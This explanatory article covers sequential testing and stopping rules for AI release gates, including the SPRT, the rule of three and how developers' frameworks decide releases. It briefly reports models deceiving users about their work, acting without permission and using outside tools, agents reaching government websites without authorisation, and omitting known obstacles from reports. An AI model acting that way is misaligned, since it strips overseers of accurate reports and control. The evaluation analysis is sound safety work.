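# Sequential testing, stopping rules and error accumulation in staged AI deployment

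## Why repeated release decisions need their own statistics

Sequential analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with making decisions while data are still arriving. In a conventional study, the analyst fixes the amount of data in advance and tests it once, at the end. In a sequential study, the analyst examines the data as they arrive and uses a stopping rule to determine when to stop collecting data and decide.

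AI developers test a model before their own staff use it, test it again before outsiders get access, and start over with the next model. Each time, they have to judge from a limited number of tests whether the model is safe enough. Ordinary statistical tests have a known error rate, commonly 5%, but that rate holds for one test on one set of data. A developer that tests repeatedly and acts on the first favourable result has a higher error rate, sometimes several times higher. Errors also accumulate over many separate decisions, even if every single test is sound.

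### One model, several gates

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 is a typical staged release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that early signs in training pointed to very strong capabilities. The company therefore held its first 24-hour alignment review (a check on whether the model might act against its developer's intentions) before opening an early version to staff on February 24. Later testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. Anthropic then gave it to a small number of partners for cyber defence and withheld it from the general public. Claude Fable 5 followed in June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* presents it as a model of the same class, made safe for general use by safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. Evidence kept arriving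 between stages. The Institute for Security and Technology points out in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most concerning behaviours emerged only in monitored internal use, after the model had passed its 24-hour review.

A much simpler case is enough to explain the statistics. A developer worries that a new model deletes files its user never asked it to touch. Before internal use, before limited release and before general release, the developer gives the model a series of test tasks and counts the tasks in which it deletes such files. Each of these points is a gate, where the model must pass a stated test before moving to the next stage. A new or modified model is a new version and must pass the gates itself. In this example, a model is dangerous if it deletes such files in at least 10% of tasks, and safe enough if it does so in at most 2%.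 These thresholds are arbitrary, chosen to keep the arithmetic short. For a serious harm, a developer would tolerate only far lower rates.

The developer sees only the count, not the true rate, so the gate can make two kinds of error. It can hold back a model that is safe enough (a false alarm, with probability α) or let through a dangerous one (a miss, with probability β). For a given amount of testing, a stricter gate lowers β but raises α. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, notes that the common rule "every test must pass" guards against misses but does not limit false alarms.

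Releasing an unsafe model and needlessly delaying a safe one are seldom equally harmful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) expresses the difference as a ratio. A regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as harmful as a needless delay should allow release only once the odds that the model is unsafe have fallen to one in a hundred.

### Which mistake is the type I error

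A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the analyst keeps unless the data count strongly against it. The usual measure of that evidence is the p-value, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) defines as the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the analysis, were true. The analyst rejects the null when p falls below a threshold, usually 0.05. This threshold limits the probability of rejecting a true null, called a type I error. It does not limit the probability of failing to reject a false null, called a type II error, which depends on how much data there are and can be very large.

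The choice of null hypothesis therefore matters. Suppose the developer chooses "the model is safe enough", runs ten tasks, and holds the model back if it deletes files in two or more of them. A model with a true deletion rate of one in fifty would be held back less than 2% of the time, so the type I error rate, here the rate of false alarms, is below 5%. But a model with a true rate of one in ten would pass 74% of the time.

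If the null hypothesis is instead that the model is dangerous, the developer may release it only if the results would be surprising from a dangerous model. Ten tasks are too few for that, because a model that deletes files in one task out of ten completes ten tasks without a deletion 35% of the time. Getting that figure below 5% takes 29 tasks without a deletion. The type I error is now missing a dangerous model, so the 5% ceiling applies to the mistake that the developer fears more. But the 29-task test produces many false alarms. A model that deletes files in one task out of fifty fails it 44% of the time.

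Both conventions are in use. Pollanen treats "acceptable" as the null, so a miss is a type II error. Drug studies often do the reverse. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives the example of bioequivalence studies, which test whether a product delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference product. The null in these studies is that the two products are not equivalent, so a type I error means wrongly declaring them equivalent. Textbooks use α for the probability of a type I error whatever the null is, so if the null is "dangerous", α is the probability of a miss.

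### Two kinds of repetition

The developer in the example repeats itself in two ways. One is by checking the results for the same model repeatedly as data accumulate. It gets one result after 29 tasks and another after 46 tasks, which include the first 29. The model's true rate stays the same throughout, and successive results share much of their data.

Developers also make release decisions about one model after another. Claude Sonnet 5 followed Fable 5 within weeks, and its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), dated June 30, reports a separate set of pre-deployment evaluations. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in the safeguards because the model's cyber capabilities had grown. Each version has its own true rate, so good results for one version do not establish the rate for the next. Sun and colleagues cite a data-analysis agent whose developers set a 10% target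 for its type I error rate. When one language model replaced another inside the agent, the estimated rate rose from 8% to 78% on one benchmark.

The chance of missing at least one dangerous version grows with the number of dangerous versions tested, even if each is tested on fresh data. Correcting for repeated looks at the results within a version does not prevent this. Even a careful limit on total error across versions is of little use if the team repeatedly checks each version's results without that correction.

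### What repeated looks do to a 5% test

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated the effect of repeated looks and found that the chance of a spurious result becomes noticeably high without a very large number of tests. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, set out the figures for doctors who run cancer trials. His calculation assumes that two treatments are equally good and that the analyst compares them at equally spaced points as patients accumulate. The trial stops the first time p falls below 0.05, and because the treatments are equally good, every such stop is a type I error.

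| Number of looks, each at the 5% level | Chance of at least one "significant" result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| no limit | 100% |

Each look at the data is another opportunity for a false positive. Because the looks share data, the overall false positive rate rises more slowly than it would for unrelated tests. Ten tests on separate data sets would yield at least one false positive 40% of the time, against 19% for ten looks at one growing set. But the rate keeps rising with more looks, because the measured difference, divided by its expected random error, drifts up and down as data come in and, with unlimited time, crosses any fixed threshold. Patra and Jha simulated a study with 100 unadjusted looks and got false positives in 37.6% of runs, which agrees with the table.

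Repeated testing inflates the error somewhat less for pass-or-fail data, which many release tests produce. *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014), a post on the blog Statistics in Seattle, re-simulated the 1969 calculation for such data, with a test after every observation. The type I error was about 17% by the 50th observation and 23% by the 100th. Counts move in whole steps, so a single nominal 5% test on a small count usually has a true error rate under 5%.

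### Testing until the result looks safe

Suppose the developer again takes "dangerous" as the null and runs the 29-task test that allows no deletions, but the model makes one. The developer is reluctant to hold back a possibly good model over one deletion, which is reasonable given the test's 44% false-alarm rate. It therefore extends the test to 46 tasks in total, because a 5% test of that size would allow one deletion. If a second deletion has occurred by then, it continues to 61 tasks, where the limit is two, and so on.

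The table below is for a model that is dangerous because it deletes files in exactly one task out of ten. The tasks are assumed to be independent.

| Tasks so far | Deletions allowed | Chance of a miss if this is the only look | Chance of a miss at this or any earlier look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| 76 | 3 | 4.7% | 10.3% |
| 89 | 4 | 5.0% | 11.5% |

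Each row is a valid 5% test for a team that looks only at that point. A team that tests at each row in turn and releases at the first pass will release the dangerous model 11.5% of the time, more than twice the stated 5%, even if nobody falsifies a result or chooses a lenient threshold. With no limit on the number of looks, a model exactly at the danger threshold would eventually pass.

The miss rate rises because the team can stop at whichever look is favourable, not because it collects extra data. A single test at 89 tasks, planned from the start, keeps the miss rate at 5% and cuts the false-alarm rate for the one-in-fifty model from 44% to about 3%. A team that instead takes "safe enough" as its null hypothesis and halts the release at the first alarming result will raise its false-alarm rate.

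### From ordnance to AI agents

Sequential analysis came out of wartime quality control. The Statistical Research Group at Columbia University advised the US military, whose tests of new ordnance could take thousands of rounds. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) retells the recollections of the group's director, W. Allen Wallis. An officer told Wallis that an experienced observer could often see much sooner whether a new design was far better or far worse than hoped. In 1943, Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman worked on the idea of a test that could stop early, then took it to the mathematician Abraham Wald. Wald expected nothing to come of it, but within days he telephoned to say that such tests existed and were more powerful than the standard ones. This work led to his sequential probability ratio test, which evaluates the evidence after every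 observation.

In Britain, Peter Armitage was working on a similar problem in fuse inspection and received Wald's report in confidence. In the interview *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, Armitage (2013) described taking the method into medicine after the war. A factory stops inspecting early to save money, whereas a trial may have to stop early because some of its patients are getting the worse treatment. Practice lagged well behind the theory. Pocock reported a survey of 40 cancer trials in which 33 had analysed results before the end; of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, link the routine use of planned interim analyses with alpha spending, which divides the permitted type I error among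 the analyses in advance, to guidance that US and European drug regulators first published in 1998.

The same problem also arose in online experiments, where firms test two variants of a web page on live visitors and watch the p-value on a dashboard. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, found that watching the p-value this way can more than double the type I error at 10,000 observations. Their remedy, a p-value that stays valid whenever the user stops, was deployed on a commercial platform in January 2015. In November 2026 Li, Hays and colleagues, in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, applied the same kind of guarantee to AI releases. In their method, a developer tests an AI system on one task after another and stops once the developer can show that the probability of encountering a new kind of failure is below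 a chosen limit.

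## What a release gate must specify, and what developers' gates specify now

The error rates in the file-deletion example hold only if the developer decides the details of the test beforehand. If the developer picks the threshold, tasks or sample size after seeing some of the results, the error rates are unknown, however sensible each choice looks. The table lists seven things to decide before the first test, with one possible set of choices for the example. These choices give the smallest single-look test that keeps both error rates at or below 5%.

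| What to fix | Answer in the file-deletion example |
|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The null hypothesis is "dangerous", so the developer must show that the model is not |
| Failure rate that counts as dangerous | 10% of tasks or more (2% or less is safe enough) |
| Absolute threshold or comparison | Absolute: the earlier model's rate plays no part |
| Unit of evidence | One task, run once, with the settings that users will get |
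| Tolerated error rates | 5% for misses, 5% for false alarms |
| Largest sample | 89 tasks, with one look at the end |
| What happens on a fail | At five or more deletions the model stays back; a repaired model is a new version and gets new tasks |

The developer has to set two rates because no test of limited size can reliably distinguish a model just above a threshold from one just below it. A model that deletes files in 5% of tasks is neither dangerous nor safe enough by these definitions, and it passes about 54% of the time. If the developer decides that 5% is already dangerous, the test needs about 400 tasks instead of 89 to keep the same error rates.

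The unit of evidence includes the conditions of each run. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported each score as the maximum at any effort setting (Fortune, 2026). Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that re-running evaluations under different conditions is a quick way to improve scores. The maximum is the cautious figure for a dangerous capability, since an attacker can also choose the best setting, but it is the least cautious figure for a safety score, because it comes from the setting in which the model behaved best.

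Developers also change their tests. OpenAI (2026) reported in the change log of GPT-6 Astra's system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations less than three weeks after the model's launch, and it added the model's results on the new versions. Without these results, a later model's score on the new versions could not show whether it had improved on GPT-6 Astra.

Developers often report alignment results as comparisons. In OpenAI's simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is an improvement, but the new rate may still be unacceptable. Comparisons also need more data, because the earlier model's rate is an estimate too. Suppose a developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and a 20% chance of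 missing a doubling of the rate from 2% to 4%. It needs about 390 tasks if it knows the old rate exactly, and about 900 on each model if it has to measure both. If the developer accepts a small loss in every comparison, the losses can add up from version to version.

A gate without a largest sample has no fail, since the team can always run more tasks. The consequence of a fail also needs settling in advance, above all the terms of a retest. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a retest in some detail. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological misuse, received access on October 26 and reported preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests from a benchmark on evading screening. OpenAI supplied updated variants on November 6. The updated model refused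 every request on that benchmark, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. (Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.)

After a weakness is fixed, a perfect score on the benchmark that exposed it is weaker evidence than the same score on new requests, because the fix can be too closely fitted to the old ones. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford raised this concern about an earlier OpenAI model in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, and asked for evidence that an improvement holds beyond the tests where the problem appeared. OpenAI did build new tests after an incident described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access,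 turned the failures into new evaluations, improved the model's alignment, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

### Zero failures and the rule of three

For serious harms, the dangerous failure rate will be far below 10%, and most tests will end without a failure. The rule of three says that after n independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/n. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For the 29 tasks completed without failure in the earlier example, the bound is 3/29, or about 10%.

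| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is not very low for a widely used product. At that rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day would fail a hundred times a day.

The rule shows how to interpret a reported rate of zero. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. Almost any reasonable number of trials would establish that the newer model did better on this test, but the upper limit on its true rate depends on how many trials were run. Zero failures in 50 trials is consistent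 with a true rate as high as about 6%, and zero in 1,000 trials with a rate as high as about 0.3%.

Like the 29-task test, any gate that allows no failures holds back many good models. Suppose the dangerous failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the developer requires 30,000 clean trials. A model that fails once in 50,000 trials, one-fifth of the dangerous rate, will fail this test 45% of the time. A larger test, planned from the start, again reduces false alarms. With about 77,500 trials and up to three failures allowed, the same model fails only 7% of the time, while the miss rate stays at 5%.

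### Correlated trials count for less

Both the formula and the table assume independent trials. Trials in test suites are seldom independent, because running 1,000 tasks 30 times each is much easier than writing 30,000 different tasks. A model that handles a task safely once will probably do so again, so a second run of the same task adds little information.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. For groups of m trials each, it is

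design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same group. It is 0 if runs of one task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if every run of a task has the same outcome. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. The table applies this to 1,000 tasks with 30 clean runs each.

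| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.29 | 23,256 | 1 in 7,800 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 7,692 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 1,935 | 1 in 650 |
| 1 | 30 | 1,000 | 1 in 330 |

A modest correlation of 0.1 thus weakens the bound almost fourfold. Repeating the same 1,000 tasks cannot make up for this, because the effective sample never exceeds 1,000/ρ, which is 10,000 here. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires more tasks.

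A test with no failures gives no information about ρ, since every outcome is the same. The developer has to assume a value or estimate it from an earlier model that sometimes failed. The formula describes the spread of an average, so it is only a rule of thumb for very rare failures. The cautious choice is to set ρ to 1 and count tasks instead of runs. Even different tasks can be related if they share a template, a code base or a simulated user. OpenAI's 54,000 Codex tasks all came from one company's internal use, so they presumably give less information than 54,000 independent tasks would. A larger sample also doesn't help detect a failure that the test cannot bring out.

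### What developers' frameworks fix in advance

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

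All three frameworks are built around capability thresholds. Crossing a threshold does not by itself stop a release, but it obliges or encourages the developer to have stronger safeguards in place. According to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of its framework's two levels, and released it with what the company called its strongest safeguards yet. This kind of gate requires judging both what the model can do and whether the safeguards suffice, and each judgement can produce false alarms and misses.

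**Burden of proof.** Anthropic's policy shifts the burden of proof when a model passes a threshold. The threshold for automated AI research is met if Anthropic determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or that the pace of AI progress has roughly doubled, plausibly because of automation. Until Anthropic makes that finding, the model counts as below the threshold. Once a model is past a threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer make "a strong argument" that the harm will not follow, and the model is presumed dangerous unless the developer does so. The threshold for sabotage by the AI itself is lower, requiring only that such sabotage be plausible.

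OpenAI applied the stricter default to capabilities in August 2026. It slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Google DeepMind's framework instead provides a buffer through "alert thresholds" on early-warning tests, which should flag a model before it reaches a critical capability.

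**The dangerous level.** The frameworks define danger mainly by what a model would enable people to do. OpenAI's, for example, concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of the three expresses its thresholds as a failure rate like the 10% in the example. OpenAI's comes nearest with its "indicator thresholds", which are test scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have crossed a danger threshold. Such a score can serve as the pass mark of a statistical test only if the developer also sets a sample size and a tolerated error rate.

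Some risks have no gate in these frameworks because pre-release tests measure them badly. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category and left it to other policies. In Fortune (2025), Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake. An anonymous safety researcher told the magazine that the change was reasonable, partly because persuasion risk is hard to evaluate before deployment.

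**Triggers and exemptions.** Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. In the current version, which is looser, Anthropic notes that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so that not every release needs a new one.

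OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risks. It excludes incremental updates unless their capabilities rise unexpectedly. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. A model exempt from the full framework may still be tested. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the related model GPT-6.1 Terra, has sections on many of the same safety and alignment evaluations as the original card.

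Deciding that a model is similar enough to skip a full assessment is itself a test, usually a quicker and less sensitive one. Suppose the quick check misses 20% of the versions that have crossed a threshold, and the full assessment misses 5% of those it receives. Together they miss 24%, almost five times the rate of the full assessment alone.

**Error rates and stopping rules.** None of the three frameworks sets a tolerated rate of misses or false alarms, a minimum or maximum sample, or a rule for when to stop testing. Anthropic says AI is developing too rapidly for it to give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It acknowledges that, as a result, developers may differ widely on what counts as a good risk assessment. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) states the company's confidence in words, which readers could convert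 into quite different numbers. It rates unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" in the models covered, but only "somewhat unlikely" in two of the four supporting claims.

Anthropic's explanation is reasonable for the overall judgement, which combines capability tests, studies of the model's internals and experience with earlier models, and which no single failure count can replace. The explanation is less convincing for the parts that are counts, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests or exceeds its permissions. A developer could fix a sample size and an error rate for those tests and leave the rest to judgement.

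The criteria also change over time. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of Anthropic's third-generation policy. Anthropic issued five versions of that policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and the August report lists updated thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Some changes were clarifications that readers had asked for. But an error rate applies to one fixed rule, so a developer that may revise the rule between tests needs to record which version applied to each model and whether it had already seen that model's results when it made the revision.

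**Who may override.** OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep the final decision inside the company. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body decides whether the case for safety is adequate. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's rules add requirements in special circumstances. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee Anthropic, must approve the risk report if a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning how much the company adds to the risk that already exists. Outside review is mandatory if the published report is significantly redacted and the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar.

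Competition can loosen the standard too. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax a requirement if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Companies can also be stricter than their frameworks require. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models in late November 2026.

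### Legal duties in California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these practices mandatory. Large developers of frontier models must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law leaves the thresholds, error rates and stopping rules to the developer. A company has some reason to keep its framework vague, since breaking it can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. Anthropic meets such legal requirements through documents separate from its scaling policy.

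The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers more of the checklist. It is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to define in advance which risks they will accept, using measurable levels with a safety margin, and to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. They also agree to decide at which points during development they will run lighter evaluations.

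The code exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process. Among other conditions, the new model must not outscore the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks by more than a negligible margin of error. On a small benchmark, however, a real increase in capability can easily look like random error. The code requires scientific rigour in evaluations but does not set a tolerated error rate, so a signatory could comply with a 5% miss rate or a 20% one.

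### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra failed at the last gate before general release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed from GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was more deceptive, not always telling users truthfully what it had or had not done. It also went ahead without asking for permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

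The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls the September 28 decision a delay, whereas Zeff reports that the company dropped the release and turned to improving the safety of future models. The next Astra model released publicly was GPT-6.2, seven weeks later.

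This case illustrates several items on the checklist: the standard was at least partly a comparison with the earlier model, the stage was internal testing, and the consequence of failing was that OpenAI held the model back. Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". In the press accounts, she described the two kinds of failure but gave no failure rates, pass mark or number of trials. OpenAI already had suitable tests, as its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on whether the earlier model obeyed restrictions and whether it deceived users. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but told the Science Media Centre that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

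Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how large the regressions were or rule out chance. Suppose two models are equally safe and a developer compares them on 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. Two or more tests will show a spurious regression 26% of the time. Chance is an unlikely explanation here because OpenAI's own researchers raised concerns about specific behaviour, but only the company could check.

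The release of GPT-6.2 Astra makes the missing pass mark more noticeable. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its system card, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That is also a regression in honest reporting, but this time the model passed. The regression may well have been much smaller than GPT-6.1's. A margin published in advance would have let readers check whether it was small enough to pass.

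Barez welcomed OpenAI's decision to stop but argued that such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process alone. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, also credited OpenAI but objected to a private company making the decision. An outside body could make that decision only if it had a stated standard, which it could also use to judge whether a model that passed should have passed.

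## Testing one model until the evidence is sufficient: Wald's sequential test

With a fixed-size gate, the developer must wait for the whole sample, even if the result is clear after a few dozen tasks. Checking early would save time, but repeating an ordinary test at every check raises the error rate. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) lets the developer check the results after every task and keeps both error rates close to their targets, because it requires stronger evidence at each check than a test run only once would.

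The encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* describes the double sampling schemes that Dodge and Romig developed from 1929, in which factory inspectors took a second sample only if the first was inconclusive. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) extended the decision whether to keep sampling to every observation.

### The running likelihood ratio

The SPRT compares two exact hypotheses. Suppose the developer in the file-deletion example tightens its standard, so that a model is safe enough if it deletes files in 1% of tasks and dangerous if it does so in 3%. The developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm (α) and a 1% chance of a miss (β). The null hypothesis is "safe enough", but the choice of null matters less than in an ordinary test, because the SPRT controls both error rates.

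The evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results are if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. For independent tasks, this is the product of one ratio per task. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the developer can keep a running total:

1. Start at zero.
2. After a deletion, add ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.099. After a clean task, add ln(0.97/0.99), which subtracts 0.0204.
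3. If the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α) = ln(0.99/0.05) = 2.99, stop and hold the model back.
4. If the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln(0.01/0.95) = −4.55, stop and let the model through.
5. Otherwise, run another task.

A deletion is much stronger evidence than a clean task, since even a dangerous model completes 97% of tasks without deleting a file. About 54 clean tasks cancel one deletion. A model that never deletes a file passes after 224 tasks, because 223 × 0.0204 falls just short of 4.55.

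Suppose instead that the model deletes files in task 60 and again in task 200. The total is −1.20 after 59 clean tasks and jumps to −0.11 at the first deletion. It then falls to −2.94 and jumps to −1.84 at the second deletion. If no more deletions follow, the total reaches −4.56 at task 333, and the model passes.

The developer can convert the whole rule into counts before the first task and needs no logarithms during the test.

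| Deletions so far | Hold the model back if the latest deletion came by task | Otherwise, let it through if there are no more deletions by task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 224 |
| 1 | – | 278 |
| 2 | – | 333 |
| 3 | 18 | 388 |
| 4 | 73 | 443 |
| 5 | 127 | 498 |
| 6 | 182 | 553 |

Checking the results after every task increases the number of clean tasks required, as the first row shows. If the developer planned a single check and allowed no deletions, 152 clean tasks would be enough to keep the miss rate at 1%. The SPRT requires 72 more, because a dangerous model also gets later chances to pass.

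### Why the bounds give roughly the stated error rates

The argument for the bounds is short. Call the upper bound on the likelihood ratio B and the lower bound A, before taking logarithms. Now consider every sequence of results that ends with the developer holding the model back. In each of them the ratio has reached at least B, so the sequence is at least B times as probable from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Adding up the probabilities of all these sequences gives 1 − β for the dangerous model and α for the safe one. Therefore

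1 − β ≥ B × α

The same reasoning for the sequences that end in a pass gives

β ≤ A × (1 − α)

If the ratio always landed exactly on a bound, both lines would be equations, and solving them would give the bounds listed above, B = (1 − β)/α and A = β/(1 − α). The argument doesn't depend on the number of looks, so the error limits still hold when the tester looks after every task.

The argument assumes that the test eventually ends. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), MIT lecture notes, proves this by showing that, under either hypothesis, the chance that the test is still running after n observations shrinks at least exponentially as n grows.

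### The expected number of tasks

The length of an SPRT depends on the results, so the developer can't know it in advance. The average length follows from Wald's equation:

expected final total = expected number of tasks × expected change per task

This equation needs a proof because the number of tasks depends on the results. The decision to run, say, the 100th task uses only the first 99 results, so the outcome of the 100th task is independent of whether the test gets that far. Its expected contribution to the total is therefore the chance of getting that far times the average change per task. Adding up these contributions over all tasks gives the equation.

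For a safe model, the average change per task is 0.01 × 1.099 − 0.99 × 0.0204 = −0.00922. The test ends near 2.99 with probability 5% and near −4.55 with probability 95%, so the average final total is about −4.18. Dividing this total by the average change per task gives an average test length of about 450 tasks. For a dangerous model, the average change is 0.0132 and the average final total is 2.91, which gives about 220 tasks.

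A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 785 tasks by the usual normal approximation, or 756 by the exact binomial calculation, with up to 12 deletions allowed. On average, the SPRT saves about 40% of the tasks if the model is safe and about 70% if it is dangerous. It detects dangerous models faster than it clears safe ones because the developer tolerates more false alarms than misses, which puts the upper bound nearer to the starting point.

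The method also helps with rarer failures, which require more trials to test for. The earlier fixed-size test for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 took about 77,500 trials. By Wald's formula, an SPRT with the same error rates needs an average of about 53,000 trials for a model that fails once in 50,000 trials, and about 29,000 for a model at the dangerous rate of 1 in 10,000. A model with no failures would pass after about 36,500 trials.

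### What the optimality theorem covers

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that if neither of a test's two error rates is higher than an SPRT's, its expected number of observations is at least as large as the SPRT's, whichever hypothesis is true. The MIT notes call this result unexpectedly strong. It means that such a test cannot reach decisions on safe models sooner than the SPRT, on average, even by taking longer over dangerous ones.

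According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the test in many cases needs on average at least 50% fewer observations than the best fixed-size test. The theorem applies only to independent observations from one unchanging distribution and two exactly specified hypotheses. It concerns the average length of the test, so a single run can still be very long. It compares tests by their actual error rates, which may differ from the rates the developer asked for. It also takes those error rates as given. Choosing them by weighing delay against harm is a separate optimal stopping problem.

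### Overshoot

The total rarely lands exactly on a bound. A deletion raises it by 1.099, so a total of 2.5 jumps to 3.6, past the upper bound of 2.99. This overshoot makes the evidence at the stopping point stronger than the bound requires, so the real false-alarm rate in the example is about 3% instead of 5%. The miss rate remains at about 1.0%, because clean tasks move the total in tiny steps and it barely overshoots the lower bound. The test also takes longer than Wald's formula predicts, averaging about 465 tasks for a safe model and about 250 for a dangerous one.

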